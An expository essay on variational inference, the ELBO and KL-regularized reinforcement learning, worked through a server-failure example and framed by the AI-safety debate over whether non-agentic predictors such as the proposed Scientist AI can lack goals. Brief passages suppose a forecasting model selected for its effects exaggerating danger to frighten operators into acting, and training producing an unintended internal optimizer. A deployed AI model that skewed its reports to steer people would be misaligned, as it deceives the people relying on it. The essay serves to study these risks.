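# Variational inference as optimization over beliefs, and whether it makes an inference machine an agent

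## Posteriors, divergences and the question of what is being optimized

Bayesian inference is a method for revising the probabilities of a set of hypotheses when new data arrive, by shifting probability toward the hypotheses that made the data likely. The rule goes back to a 1763 essay by Thomas Bayes and, in a form close to the modern one, to Laplace in 1774. Statisticians and machine-learning engineers use it when they want probabilities for many possibilities instead of a single best guess.

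Almost nobody can apply Bayes' rule exactly outside small problems. A common substitute is variational inference, in which a program adjusts a probability distribution until a score stops improving. This is optimization, but people also use that word for a chess engine choosing moves to win a game or a thermostat controlling a room's temperature. Whether these are the same activity bears on a claim in AI safety that a machine that only infers is not an agent, meaning here a system that selects outputs because of the outcomes they bring about.

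### A server, a warning and Bayes' rule

Suppose an operator runs a server that may fail tonight. From past records, the operator estimates the probability of failure at 0.2. This is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before the new data. The monitoring software gives a warning with probability 0.9 if the server will fail and 0.3 if it will not. Those two numbers are the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under each hypothesis. The warning appeared this morning.

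There are two ways to get a warning. The server was going to fail and the software caught it, which has probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, or the server was going to be fine and the software raised a false alarm, which has probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The sum, 0.42, is the evidence: the total probability that the model gave to what happened. Bayes' rule divides the failing share by the total:

posterior = prior × likelihood / evidence = 0.18 / 0.42 = 0.429

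The posterior is the belief distribution that Bayes' rule computes from a prior, a likelihood and the data. The warning roughly doubled the probability of failure but left it below one half, because false alarms on healthy nights are common. That probability is correct only relative to the prior, likelihood and data used to compute it. *Generalized Variational Inference* (Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, 2019) lists three things a statistician assumes when using a posterior: a prior worth taking into account, a likelihood that matches how the data arise, and enough computing power to calculate the posterior.

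Computing power is the first limit on calculating a posterior exactly. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for a single hypothesis takes little computation, but the posterior also requires the evidence, which is the sum of those products over every hypothesis. The server example had only two hypotheses. A machine with fifty components, each either sound or faulty, has more than a quadrillion combinations, and when the unknown is a continuous quantity, the sum becomes an integral that usually has no closed form. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday example. The probability of wet grass given rain is easy to state, but finding the probability of rain given wet grass requires summing over the other weather that might have wetted the grass, and over unmentioned possibilities such as whether someone turned on the sprinklers.

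### Closing the gap without knowing the answer

Variational inference gets around the sum by way of a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average under q of the logarithm of q over p:

KL(q||p) = Σ q(h) ln [q(h) / p(h)]

The letter q stands for the belief distribution, the probabilities over hypotheses that a system holds or reports and that inference adjusts. With two hypotheses, one number fixes the distribution, so q can be the reported probability that the server will fail. The KL divergence KL(q||p) is zero when q and p are equal and positive otherwise. The order of the two distributions matters, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. In the server example, KL(prior||posterior) is 0.117 and KL(posterior||prior) is 0.134.

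A program that lacks the posterior cannot compute KL(q||posterior) directly. It can compute the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO(q) = average under q of ln(likelihood) − KL(q||prior)

Both terms use only the prior and the likelihood. The average log-likelihood rises as q puts more probability on hypotheses that made the data likely, and the KL term subtracts more the further q moves from the prior. Bayes' rule says that prior times likelihood equals posterior times evidence, and substituting this into the definition gives

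ELBO(q) = ln(evidence) − KL(q||posterior)

The evidence does not depend on q. Anything that raises the ELBO therefore brings q closer to the posterior, in the KL sense, by exactly the same amount, and since a KL divergence is never negative, the ELBO can never exceed the log of the evidence. Hence "lower bound". For the server, with figures rounded to three places:

| q (probability of failure) | Average log-likelihood | KL from q to prior | ELBO | Gap to ln 0.42 |
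|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (the prior) | −0.984 | 0 | −0.984 | 0.117 |
| 0.429 (the posterior) | −0.733 | 0.134 | −0.868 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.545 | 0.382 | −0.927 | 0.059 |
| 1 | −0.105 | 1.609 | −1.715 | 0.847 |

At q = 0.2 the program's belief equals the prior, so the divergence from the prior is zero and the ELBO is 0.2 ln 0.9 + 0.8 ln 0.3 = −0.984. At the posterior the ELBO reaches −0.868, which is ln 0.42. The difference is 0.117, and computing KL(q||posterior) directly gives the same figure: 0.2 ln(0.2/0.429) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.571) = −0.152 + 0.269. In the last row, certainty of failure has the best average log-likelihood of any q, so a program that maximized that term alone would end there. Knoblauch and colleagues make the general point that without the divergence from the prior, the solution collapses onto the single best-fitting hypothesis.

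A program finds the maximum of the ELBO by following its slope, which here is ln(0.9/0.3) + ln(0.2/0.8) − ln(q/(1 − q)). At q = 0.2 the slope is about 1.10, so the program raises q. At q = 0.6 it is about −0.69, so the program lowers q. The slope is zero where q/(1 − q) = 0.75, so the program reaches the posterior, q of about 0.429, without computing the evidence.

In practice the engineer also restricts the search to a family of distributions simple enough to handle, and variational inference means maximizing the ELBO over that family. Even the best member of the family may not match the exact posterior. If the program could report only multiples of 0.25, it would settle on 0.5, and a gap of 0.010 would remain however long it ran. Engineers can also save computation with amortized inference, in which they train a neural network once to output approximate posteriors for any query, instead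 of running a new optimization each time. The main alternative, Markov chain Monte Carlo, draws a long chain of random samples. Bengio and colleagues describe it as often slow and inaccurate, and they favor amortized inference.

### What the word "optimization" runs together

The climb from 0.2 to 0.429 is optimization in the textbook sense. Scheduling software also optimizes in this sense when it selects which jobs to move off the server to keep it running. The two differ in what the procedure varies, what scores the result, and whether the result feeds back into the world.

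The easiest difference to see is in what gets varied. The inference program varies a probability, an engineer who amortizes inference varies the parameters of a network, perhaps billions of them, and the scheduler varies an action. This difference is probably also the least informative, because a reinforcement learner, a system trained by reward for what its actions achieve, is also produced by varying network parameters. Two training runs can adjust the same kind of object with the same algorithm and produce very different machines.

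The ELBO for the server depends on the prior, the likelihood and this morning's warning, all of which are fixed before the optimization begins. Tonight's outcome doesn't affect it, so q = 0.429 is the maximum whether or not the server fails. The scheduler, however, is scored on uptime or a forecast of uptime, so a plan that leads to a failed server scores worse.

Feedback has two links. The first is the output's effect on the world. Suppose the operator reads "0.429", becomes alarmed and shifts the load elsewhere, and the server keeps running through the night. The output has prevented a failure, although nothing in the optimization aimed at that. The second link is the influence of such effects on which network is kept. Suppose the software's vendor compares several versions of the forecasting network over a year and keeps the one whose customers had the fewest failures. The effects of the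 forecasts are now part of the score, so a network that exaggerates the danger could beat a more accurate one by frightening operators into acting. Each forecast is still a probability, and each network may still have come from maximizing an ELBO, so the mathematics of the inner procedure alone would not reveal the change.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019), a researcher on the theory of agents, drew a related distinction between two clusters of things that "optimizer" covers. His typical example of selection is an algorithm such as simulated annealing, which constructs a candidate, gets a score for it, and tries again. It can construct any candidate in the space, a candidate's score does not depend on which others it tried before, and only the final output counts. His typical example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and actuators.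 The missile follows one path and cannot go back to try another. Each adjustment changes which adjustments remain possible, and any alternatives we might judge its success against are counterfactual.

Variational inference looks like selection. The program can evaluate the ELBO at a parameter value of 0.9 and then at 0.4 without the first evaluation affecting the second, and a bad intermediate value does no harm. In large problems the program only estimates the ELBO from random samples, but Demski counts stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, as selection despite its noisy feedback, and he gives neural-network learning as an example.

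Not everyone accepts that classification. The post *Optimisation* draws a similar distinction, between behavior shaped by selection and behavior guided by predictions, and classes gradient descent as selection. One commenter objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates from which to eliminate any. Another replied that one can regard it as choosing among all the small steps available from its current point. The disagreement matters little for inference, because on either description the intermediate values of q have no consequences outside the computation.

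More importantly, the two kinds can nest. A chess program controls a real game, in which every move counts, by searching through imagined moves that it can evaluate and discard. Demski compares the difference in such a case to that between map and territory, since the search is judged by the program's model and the controller by the actual game. An inference engine could be part of a controller in the same way. A system may also control without any internal search. Demski's examples range from thermostats through plants to guided missiles, and he suspects that things become agent-like at some point before explicit search. An amortized network is an awkward case because, once training ends, it may not search at all and may only make a single pass from query to probability. The selection then happened during training, and the remaining question is whether the trained network's outputs steer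 anything.

The contrast between selection and control disappears if every internal search also optimizes the world. One commenter on *Selection vs Control* proposed this, since a computer's memory is physical and the search reliably pushes it into certain configurations. Another answered that a search runs inside a model of the world, and if the model is wrong, the search may optimize nothing in the environment. The proposal is true of memory, but it would also make a program that sorts a list of names an optimizer of the world, so it doesn't help with the case people worry about, where the optimization extends beyond the machine. Demski himself ended up unsure, thinking that selection and control might be two kinds of analysis more than two kinds of object, with some systems needing both. If so, classifying variational inference as selection describes how the fitting works but doesn't settle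 what the fitted system does once people rely on it.

### The dispute

Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators make the fullest case that an inference machine is not an agent. They propose a non-agentic system, the Scientist AI, that would explain data and answer questions with probabilities instead of acting. In their account, agency is a matter of degree and has three parts: affordances (the scope of a system's possible actions), goal-directedness and intelligence. A classifier trained on log-likelihood, they say, has no goal-directedness because it does not prefer one state of its environment to another. Yet their paper also describes learning, planning and reasoning as optimization problems, and it proposes to approximate posteriors by amortized variational inference.

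Later documents also describe a predictor that is not an agent. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system, promises honest predictions from a machine that pursues no goals of its own. The accompanying paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes predicting agents from being one and relies on a training objective that acts as a divergence from the posterior. Potash (2026), an outside researcher, similarly describes a non-agentic Predictor in *Latent Coherence*, with an objective minimized only by the posterior.

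Nobody in the dispute denies that optimization builds the machine, but they disagree about how much follows from that. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) itself locates the difficulty in this optimization, because the process that trains the estimator must not acquire goals.

On one view, inference is literally optimization, since, as Knoblauch and colleagues explain, even the exact posterior is the solution of a minimization problem. On a second view, the mathematical form alone isn't enough to distinguish forming beliefs from acting, because earning reward while staying close to a reference distribution has the same form as fitting a posterior, an observation Tomasz Korbak and colleagues developed for language models. Bengio and colleagues hold that fitting beliefs to fixed data differs in kind from steering the world, provided that training never favors a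 predictor because of the effects of its predictions. Philosophers have argued over a version of the question that doesn't involve machines. They ask whether someone who adopts beliefs because they are likely to be accurate is making a choice, and whether such a person should accept one false belief in order to gain many true ones.

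## The view that inference is literally optimization

The posterior given by Bayes' rule is also the solution to a minimization problem, although the rule itself doesn't appear to minimize or maximize anything. This is true of exact inference as well as the approximations that engineers use. Imre Csiszár published a version of this result in 1975, as did Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan, and Arnold Zellner rediscovered it for statistics in 1988. This result is the main support for the view that inference is optimization.

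### The theorem and its proof

Take a prior and a likelihood, consider every possible probability distribution q over the hypotheses, and give each one a score J:

J(q) = average under q of [−ln(likelihood)] + KL(q||prior)

The theorem is that, for any number of hypotheses, the posterior has a strictly lower score than every other distribution. J is the ELBO with its sign reversed, so the server table has already shown this for four values of q.

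The short proof that Knoblauch and colleagues give rewrites J as a KL divergence plus a constant. The identity for the ELBO already has this form, and reversing its signs gives

J(q) = KL(q||posterior) − ln(evidence)

Only the KL divergence depends on q, so the proof is complete if that divergence is never negative and is zero only at the posterior. Write p for the posterior. The logarithm of a positive number x is at most x − 1, and the two are equal only at x = 1. Therefore

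−KL(q||p) = Σ q(h) ln [p(h)/q(h)] ≤ Σ q(h) [p(h)/q(h) − 1] ≤ 0

and both sides are zero only if p and q agree on every hypothesis. For the server, the lowest possible J is −ln 0.42 = 0.868, at q = 0.429.

The proof assumes little beyond the evidence being finite and nonzero. Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces*, show that the optimization form still holds when each hypothesis is an entire function, such as a curve of temperature over time, and no ordinary probability density exists. Knoblauch and colleagues argue from the theorem that anyone who adopts a posterior has committed to J as the right objective, and that the posterior is a suitable belief if and only if J is a suitable objective. On their account, a person who applies Bayes' formula by hand is solving an optimization problem.

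Engineers also use the same mathematics to look for the highest points of arbitrary functions. In *Natural Variational Annealing for Multimodal Optimization*, Le Minh, Arbel and colleagues (2025) maximize the average of a function under q plus q's entropy, a measure of how spread out q is, multiplied by a number they call the temperature. If the function is ln(prior × likelihood) and the temperature is 1, the quantity they maximize is the ELBO. As the temperature falls toward zero, q concentrates on the function's peaks. In the server example, q's probability of failure is 0.429 at a temperature of 1 and 0.053 at a temperature of 0.1. In the limit, q becomes certain that the server will survive the night, the likelier outcome. In this formula, only the temperature separates Bayes' rule, which assigns probability in proportion to prior × likelihood, from a search for the single most likely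 outcome.

### Zellner's accounting of information

In *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem* (1988), Zellner gave the minimization an interpretation. He treats inference as a process with inputs and outputs. The prior and the likelihood go in, and the revised distribution q and the evidence come out. He measures the information in each by the average of its logarithm under q, and he wants a rule whose output contains exactly as much information as its input. The difference between the two is

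output − input = average under q of [ln q + ln(evidence) − ln(prior) − ln(likelihood)] = KL(q||posterior)

Suppose the operator sees the warning but keeps q at 0.2. On Zellner's measures, the output is −1.368 and the input is −1.485, so the output exceeds the input by 0.117. At q = 0.429, both are −1.550. Bayes' rule is the only rule that makes them equal, and Zellner calls it 100% efficient because it neither loses information nor adds any. The physicist Edwin Jaynes, commenting in the same issue of the journal, thought this might win over people whom arguments from logical consistency had not persuaded, since nearly everyone wants a procedure that doesn't ignore its data or make things up.

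The other commentators were less satisfied. José Bernardo could not see why an average log-likelihood should count as information, and asked what it was information about. Solomon Kullback, after whom the KL divergence is partly named, would have reversed the signs, which turns the operator's 0.117 from information added into information lost. Zellner counts the information in the prior as an input, which is odd because its value depends on the answer. He takes every average under q, so the information in the prior is −0.500 when the operator stays at 0.2 and −0.817 at the posterior, although the prior is the same.

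Bernardo also offered a rival reading, in which the distribution a person reports is an action that earns a utility. If the utility is one of the many proper scoring rules, under which people maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe, the best action is to report the Bayesian posterior. Zellner replied that his theorem was "fundamentally different" because no utilities entered it, and that it dealt with "information processing, not utility-maximizing behavior". So although Bernardo had shown that nearly the same mathematics solves a decision problem, Zellner, who brought the optimization form into statistics, did not think it made inference a way of pursuing anything.

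### What the computer varies

The theorem ranges over all distributions, but a computer searches only a restricted family. In the common "mean-field" family, the program treats the unknowns as independent and gives each one its own factor of q.

The classical algorithm for this family is coordinate ascent, which adjusts each factor in turn while holding the others fixed, and repeats until the ELBO stops rising. Suppose the server has failed and only the disk and the power supply could be responsible. Each had a prior probability of 0.1 of being faulty, independently of the other, and either fault would certainly bring the server down. The exact posterior gives 0.474 to a faulty disk alone, 0.474 to a faulty power supply alone and 0.053 to both. Each part is therefore faulty with probability 0.526.

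A mean-field program stores two numbers, the probability that the disk is faulty and the probability that the power supply is faulty. Suppose both start at 0.1 and the program updates the disk first. The failure rules out the case where neither part is faulty, but any disk probability below 1 would give that case some probability and make the ELBO minus infinity. The program therefore sets the disk's probability to 1. A faulty disk fully accounts for the failure, so the power supply's probability stays at its prior of 0.1, and further cycles change nothing. If the program had updated the power supply first, it would have ended with the power supply at 1 and the disk at 0.1. Both answers have an ELBO of ln 0.1, which is 0.642 below the log-evidence and the highest that any member of the family can reach.

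This is an extreme case of two well-known failings. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, report that variational inference generally understates the posterior's uncertainty, and *Amortized Variational Inference* (2022), a systematic review, warns that coordinate ascent may settle on a poor solution because the mean-field family ignores correlations. The program here varied a pair of numbers in memory while analyzing one failure, and it would start again for the next.

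Gradient ascent moves all the parameters together. As *Introducing Variational Inference in Statistics and Data Science Curriculum* (2023) explains, each update adds the slope of the ELBO times a chosen step size, and the program stops when the ELBO barely changes. Go back to the morning of the warning. At q = 0.2 the slope is 1.10, so with a step size of 0.1 the program moves to

q = 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.10 = 0.310

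and the gap to the log-evidence falls from 0.117 to 0.030. The next two steps lead to 0.361 and 0.389. They get shorter because the slope flattens near the top.

A step size of 1 would have taken q to 1.30, which is not a probability. Engineers often avoid this by varying the log-odds, ln[q/(1 − q)], which can take any value. They may also use the natural gradient, as Le Minh and colleagues do, which divides the slope by a measure of how sensitive the distribution is to the parameter. In the server example, the natural gradient equals the posterior's log-odds minus the current log-odds, so one step of size 1 reaches the posterior from any starting point. Starting from the prior, that step adds ln 3, or 1.10, to log-odds of −1.39. This gradient ascent step is the same addition that Bayes' rule requires, because the warning is three times as likely before a failure as before a quiet night.

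With a billion documents, calculating the slope even once takes a lot of computation. Stochastic gradient ascent estimates it from a random sample of the data, so a single step may lower the ELBO, although the steps generally raise it. Blei and colleagues recommend variational inference for problems of this size, and suggest sampling methods for a small dataset that took twenty years to collect. In all the methods so far, the program varies the parameters of q after the data have arrived.

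In amortized inference, the program instead adjusts the weights of a network, and it does so during training, before anyone asks the question. For the server, it could have the network output a q for each of many past mornings, with and without warnings, and adjust the weights to raise the average ELBO. It wouldn't need records of whether the server later failed, because the prior and the likelihood are enough to compute the ELBO for each q. A well-trained network would output 0.429 after a warning and 0.034 after a morning without one. When tonight's query comes in, the network computes its output in one fixed pass, without changing its weights.

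### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge argues in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, that this difference in timing matters for safety. In his terms, direct optimization works out the best response to a new situation on the spot, as a chess program does when it searches the tree of possible moves. Amortized optimization learns from a dataset how to map problems to solutions, then applies that mapping to new problems.

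Direct and amortized optimizers would differ most clearly if they had unlimited computing power. A direct optimizer would find the best possible solution, whereas an amortized one would find the Bayesian posterior over the solutions in its data. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves AI alignment. The training data contains no such book, but it does contain plenty of speculation about the subject. A model that estimated its data better would therefore be better at producing such speculation, but no closer to the solution.

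Millidge concludes that amortized systems are probably much safer than direct optimizers. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can do things arbitrarily far from anything it has done before. An amortized system stays close to its data, and more computation only improves its estimate of the posterior. If that posterior gives little probability to dangerous behavior, improving the system should make such behavior rarer. The main remaining danger would then be misgeneralization, in which the network wrongly gives probability to something harmful. However, he thinks advanced systems will most likely mix the two approaches, as the Go program AlphaGo did by combining a learned network with search.

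Readers of the post questioned whether modeling a distribution makes a system safe. "Everything can be phrased as distribution modelling!" one wrote, adding that a perfect dataset of a superintelligence's actions would also be just data. Another pointed out that a reinforcement learner with more computing power mostly uses it to gather more experience. If that experience includes the harmful solutions that a direct optimizer would have found, an amortized system will learn to reproduce them. These objections seem to me only partly right as applied to Millidge's claim, which was limited to posteriors that give such behavior little probability. They do show that the safety comes from what the data contains.

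Millidge himself raised another difficulty, which is that the best way for a network to output correct answers might be to run a direct search internally. Training would then have produced a direct optimizer without anyone intending it. He thought that a single pass of fixed length left little room for such a search, but he was less sure about models that read their own earlier output. Language models now routinely do this when they write long chains of reasoning before answering.

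Millidge's mathematical example of direct optimization is variational inference run afresh on a single data point. The program that settled on a faulty disk was therefore a direct optimizer, yet the worst it could do by itself was misdiagnose a server. A reinforcement learner that moves a robot arm by learned habit, without planning, is amortized. The danger Millidge describes comes from an open-ended search over actions, and we can't tell from when a system searches whether it searches over actions or beliefs.

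### The deflationary objection

A skeptic can accept the theorem and deny that it shows much, because almost anything can be described as minimizing something. A calculator that returns 4 for 2 + 2 has returned the number x that minimizes (x − 4)², and we can describe any machine with a definite output this way by defining the objective as the distance from that output. A hanging chain takes the shape that minimizes its potential energy without trying out other shapes. If inference is optimization only in this sense, calling it optimization is no evidence that an inference machine searches for anything, let alone that it has goals.

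Some Bayesian updates are as simple as the calculator's sum. Suppose the operator wants to estimate the server's nightly failure rate and starts with a beta distribution, a standard family for unknown rates, with counts of 2 for failures and 8 for quiet nights. Its mean is 0.2. Over the next ten nights the server fails five times. The posterior is another beta distribution, with counts of 7 and 13 and a mean of 0.35. Statisticians call such a prior conjugate because the posterior stays in the same family. The program does two additions without comparing candidates or computing a score, and the theorem still applies to its answer.

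J is also not the only objective that the posterior minimizes. For the server, the squared difference between q and 0.429 would work equally well. Knoblauch and colleagues concede that infinitely many objectives share the solution, but they regard most of them as tautological. One must already know the 0.429 to write down the squared difference, whereas J contains only the prior and the likelihood, so J helps to explain where the posterior comes from.

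There is also a reason for J to use the KL divergence rather than another divergence. *Coherent Information Deletion* (Montcho, Rue and Filippone, 2026) describes a 2016 result by Bissiri and colleagues, which starts from the requirement that processing two pieces of data in turn must give the same belief as processing them together. Among objectives that add an expected loss to a smooth divergence from the prior, only those with the KL divergence, up to a scale factor, meet this requirement. If a second, independent warning with the same error rates reaches the operator, Bayes' rule moves q from 0.429 to 0.692, the same value it gives if both warnings arrive at once. With KL(prior||q) in place of KL(q||prior), q would be 0.703 after the warnings in turn and 0.679 after the two together. Montcho and colleagues prove a matching result for removing data, so deleting the second warning returns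 q to 0.429.

These are good reasons to prefer J as a description of Bayes' rule. But a program that computes a posterior with two additions is still not searching, so the skeptic is right about posteriors computed by formula.

### When the objective decides the answer

The objection is much weaker once the program has to choose from a restricted family. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that standard variational inference minimizes the same J as exact inference, but over fewer distributions, so it returns the best member of the family as measured by J. Objectives that are all minimized by the exact posterior may have different minimizers within the family. In the failed-server example, a program that minimizes KL(q||posterior) over the mean-field family ends up certain that one particular part is faulty. One that minimizes KL(posterior||q) over the same family gives each part a probability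 of 0.526. Each probability is correct on its own, but together they give a probability of 0.224 to the impossible case that neither part is faulty.

If both programs had been able to choose from the whole set of distributions, they would have returned the posterior, and an observer could have predicted the answer from Bayes' rule without knowing which objective the engineer had chosen. With the restricted family, the observer needs to know the objective, the family and, for coordinate ascent, which part the program updated first. The engineer writes the objective before the program runs, whereas we made up the calculator's objective to fit an output we already knew. The program then adjusts its answer to increase that objective, and a different objective leads to a different diagnosis. The optimization is therefore part of how the machine arrives at its answer. Since nearly all large-scale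 inference is approximate, the same is true of most of the systems in dispute.

Knoblauch and colleagues go further and argue that anyone who accepts J should regard every other method as second best within the family, provided that J is the right objective and the family contains a distribution reasonably close to the posterior. The mean-field family for the failed server does not meet the second condition, and an operator deciding which parts to order might well prefer the two figures of 0.526 to a false certainty.

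The choice of objective also affects amortized networks, where optimization finishes before anyone uses the system. A simple example is a network that outputs the same probability of failure every morning, whether or not there is a warning. If engineers trained it to maximize the average ELBO, it would output 0.114. If they trained it on records of actual failures, scoring it by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened, it would output 0.2, the true base rate. The operator's machine computes neither objective, but its output depends on which one the engineers used.

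## The view that the same optimization selects actions

Companies that build chatbots usually start with a language model trained to continue text, then adjust it to give answers people like. The common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Engineers then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model while staying close to its original behavior. This is KL-regularized reward maximization, and its objective has the same form as the ELBO. The main argument that inference and choice do not differ in kind rests on this shared form.

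### Reward in the place of log-likelihood

Let q now be a distribution over actions, which for a language model are the texts it might write. The reference distribution gives the probability of each action before any reward enters, r(a) is the reward for action a, and β is a positive number that sets the cost of moving away from the reference. The objective is

F(q) = average under q of r(a) − β KL(q||reference)

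Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that maximizing F amounts to minimizing the KL divergence from a fixed target distribution:

target(a) = reference(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of reference(a) × exp(r(a)/β) over all actions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To get from one form to the other, take the logarithm of the target and multiply by β:

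r(a) + β ln reference(a) = β ln target(a) + β ln Z

The left side appears inside F as soon as one writes out the KL term. Putting the right side in its place gives

F(q) = β ln Z − β KL(q||target)

Z does not depend on q, so F is highest when q equals the target. The ELBO had the same two parts, and the proof that the posterior is the best belief distribution carries over unchanged. After dividing F by β, the terms match one for one:

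| Inference (the ELBO) | Choice (F divided by β) |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Action |
| Prior | Reference distribution |
| Log-likelihood | Reward divided by β |
| KL(q‖prior) | KL(q‖reference) |
| Log-evidence | ln Z |
| Posterior | Target distribution |

Suppose the server's operator has to decide whether to restart it. After the warning, the server has a 0.571 chance of getting through the night if nobody touches it, and a restart would raise this to 0.95. Let the reference give the two actions equal probability, let the reward be the logarithm of the chance of survival, and set β to 1:

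| q (probability of restarting) | Average reward | KL from q to reference | F | Gap to ln Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the reference) | −0.305 | 0 | −0.305 | 0.032 |
| 0.624 (the target) | −0.242 | 0.031 | −0.273 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.051 | 0.693 | −0.744 | 0.471 |

A program that maximized reward alone would always restart, just as one that maximized log-likelihood alone would assign probability 1 to failure. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse in language models, because the model puts all its probability on the single text with the highest reward. They point out that collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers have seen milder versions in translation, summarization and code generation, where models trained on reward lose fluency and variety.

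Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for adjusting language models. They argue partly from Generative Distributional Control, a method that minimizes the KL divergence in the other order and so averages under the target instead of under q. Its objective is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, but its results are comparable. They attribute the good results to the divergence, because minimizing a divergence works well without maximizing reward, while maximizing reward without a divergence leads to collapse. They therefore classify the common recipe as Bayesian inference.

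But if tuning a chatbot to please people is inference, then a process can be inference and still select outputs for the reward they earn. Korbak and colleagues wanted to change how engineers think about fine-tuning, but their result also removes an easy defense of inference machines, that a system trained to approximate a posterior can't be pursuing anything.

### Conditioning on success

In their proof, Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no variable that is true with probability exp(r). The reward must be zero or negative for this to be a probability. If r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then the target is the distribution of the model's texts given that they are inoffensive. In the server example exp(r) is the chance of survival, so the target is the reference conditioned on "no failure":

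P(restart | no failure) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.571) = 0.62

A program could get this answer by simulation. It picks one of the two actions at random, simulates the night, and discards the run if the server fails. In 1,000 runs, the server survives in about 475 of the 500 with a restart and 286 of the 500 without one. Of the 761 runs that remain, 62% include a restart. If the program then picks one of these runs at random and carries out its action on the real server, it will restart the server more often than not, because restarts prevent failures. Conditioning on success therefore favors the action more likely to succeed, even though the program never compares the two. Engineers do the same with language models when they discard unacceptable outputs and sample again, which Korbak and colleagues count as another method of approximating the same posterior.

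A probability of 0.62 is a weak preference, but the engineer can strengthen it by having the program keep a run only if the same action brings the server through ten independent simulated nights. About 299 runs with a restart and 2 without pass this test, so the probability of restarting rises to 0.99. Setting β to 0.1 has the same effect, because both changes raise the likelihood ratio, 0.95/0.571, to the tenth power. β works like the temperature in Le Minh and colleagues' annealing method. As it falls toward zero, inference approaches ordinary maximization, and the probability that the program picks the best action approaches 1.

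The result also depends on the reference. Suppose operators restart only one in ten servers after a warning, and the program takes this habit as its reference. Conditioning on one good night then gives restarting a probability of only 0.16, because operators did nothing on most good nights. Drawing an action from that distribution imitates what operators did on those nights, which is a poor plan when a restart is clearly better. With β at 0.1, the probability of restarting is 0.95. Conditioning once may therefore not select the best action, but a small enough β makes that action likely whenever the reference gives it some probability.

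The planner's answer is right only if two further conditions hold. First, the 0.95 must be the chance of survival if someone restarts the server. Past records might give a lower figure, because operators tend to restart machines that are already in trouble. Second, the reward must be the logarithm of the chance of success. With a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for failure, and β at 1, the target gives restarting a probability of 0.59 instead of 0.62. This target still solves a KL-regularized problem, but it isn't the reference conditioned on "no failure".

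The equivalence concerns the best possible q. A real network may be unable to represent the target, or its training may stop before reaching it. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) says that training on human feedback amounts to conditioning "in the limit". He distinguishes this from the stronger hypothesis that the models engineers produce are best understood as conditioned versions of the original. He also lists as future work whether different objectives encourage dangerous capabilities such as agentic behavior, so he does not take the shared form to settle that question.

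### Posterior samplers and reinforcement learning

Korbak and colleagues started from reinforcement learning and arrived at inference. A second group of results goes from inference to reinforcement learning, and concerns generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, a method from Yoshua Bengio's own research. GFlowNets build an object piece by piece and are trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a score. If the score is prior × likelihood, the finished objects are samples from the posterior, and the program never has to compute the evidence by summing over every hypothesis.

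The server failed because of its disk, its power supply or both. A GFlowNet could build a diagnosis by naming one faulty part, then either stopping or adding the other. The scores are 0.09 for each part alone and 0.01 for both, which add up to 0.19.

One could try to train this sampler by entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, which maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping the choices random. This is KL-regularized reward maximization with a reference that gives all available actions equal probability. If the reward is the logarithm of the score, given when the diagnosis is finished, the optimal policy takes each path with probability proportional to the score at its end. But two paths lead to "both", since either part can come first, so that diagnosis counts twice. Its probability becomes 0.02/0.20 = 0.10, nearly double its posterior probability of 0.053. Because of this bias, Bengio's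 group had concluded that the two methods were equivalent only when a single path leads to each object.

Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, showed that a correction to the reward removes the bias. For each partly built object, the engineer sets in advance the probability that each of its pieces was the last one added. For "both", this could be one half for the disk and one half for the power supply. The correction adds the logarithm of that probability, −0.693, to the reward for the step. Each path to "both" now has a weight of 0.005, which gives "both" the correct total of 0.01. The optimal policy names either part first with equal probability, stops there with probability 0.947, and so samples from the exact posterior.

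Their theorem holds for a finite set of objects, built in steps that never loop back and that each have one certain result. The engineer must fix the backward probabilities beforehand, apply no discount to later rewards, and give the entropy bonus a weight of exactly 1. Under these conditions the optimal reinforcement learner and the GFlowNet follow the same policy. Tiapkin and colleagues also prove that, for any policy,

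expected reward plus bonus = ln Z − KL(policy's paths||target paths)

In the diagnosis example, the evidence Z is 0.19, the prior probability that the server would fail. The reinforcement learner's objective is therefore at most the log-evidence, and any shortfall is a KL divergence, which is 0.018 for the uncorrected policy. This objective is the ELBO, with whole paths in place of hypotheses.

Korbak says in his thesis that most algorithms of this kind can't be described as minimizing a single KL divergence, because as they run they repeatedly revise their estimate of how good each action is, and with it the distribution they are trying to match. This is compatible with the account by Tiapkin and colleagues, which describes what the policy's total score adds up to. An algorithm can approach a fixed target even if the distribution it tries to match changes at each step.

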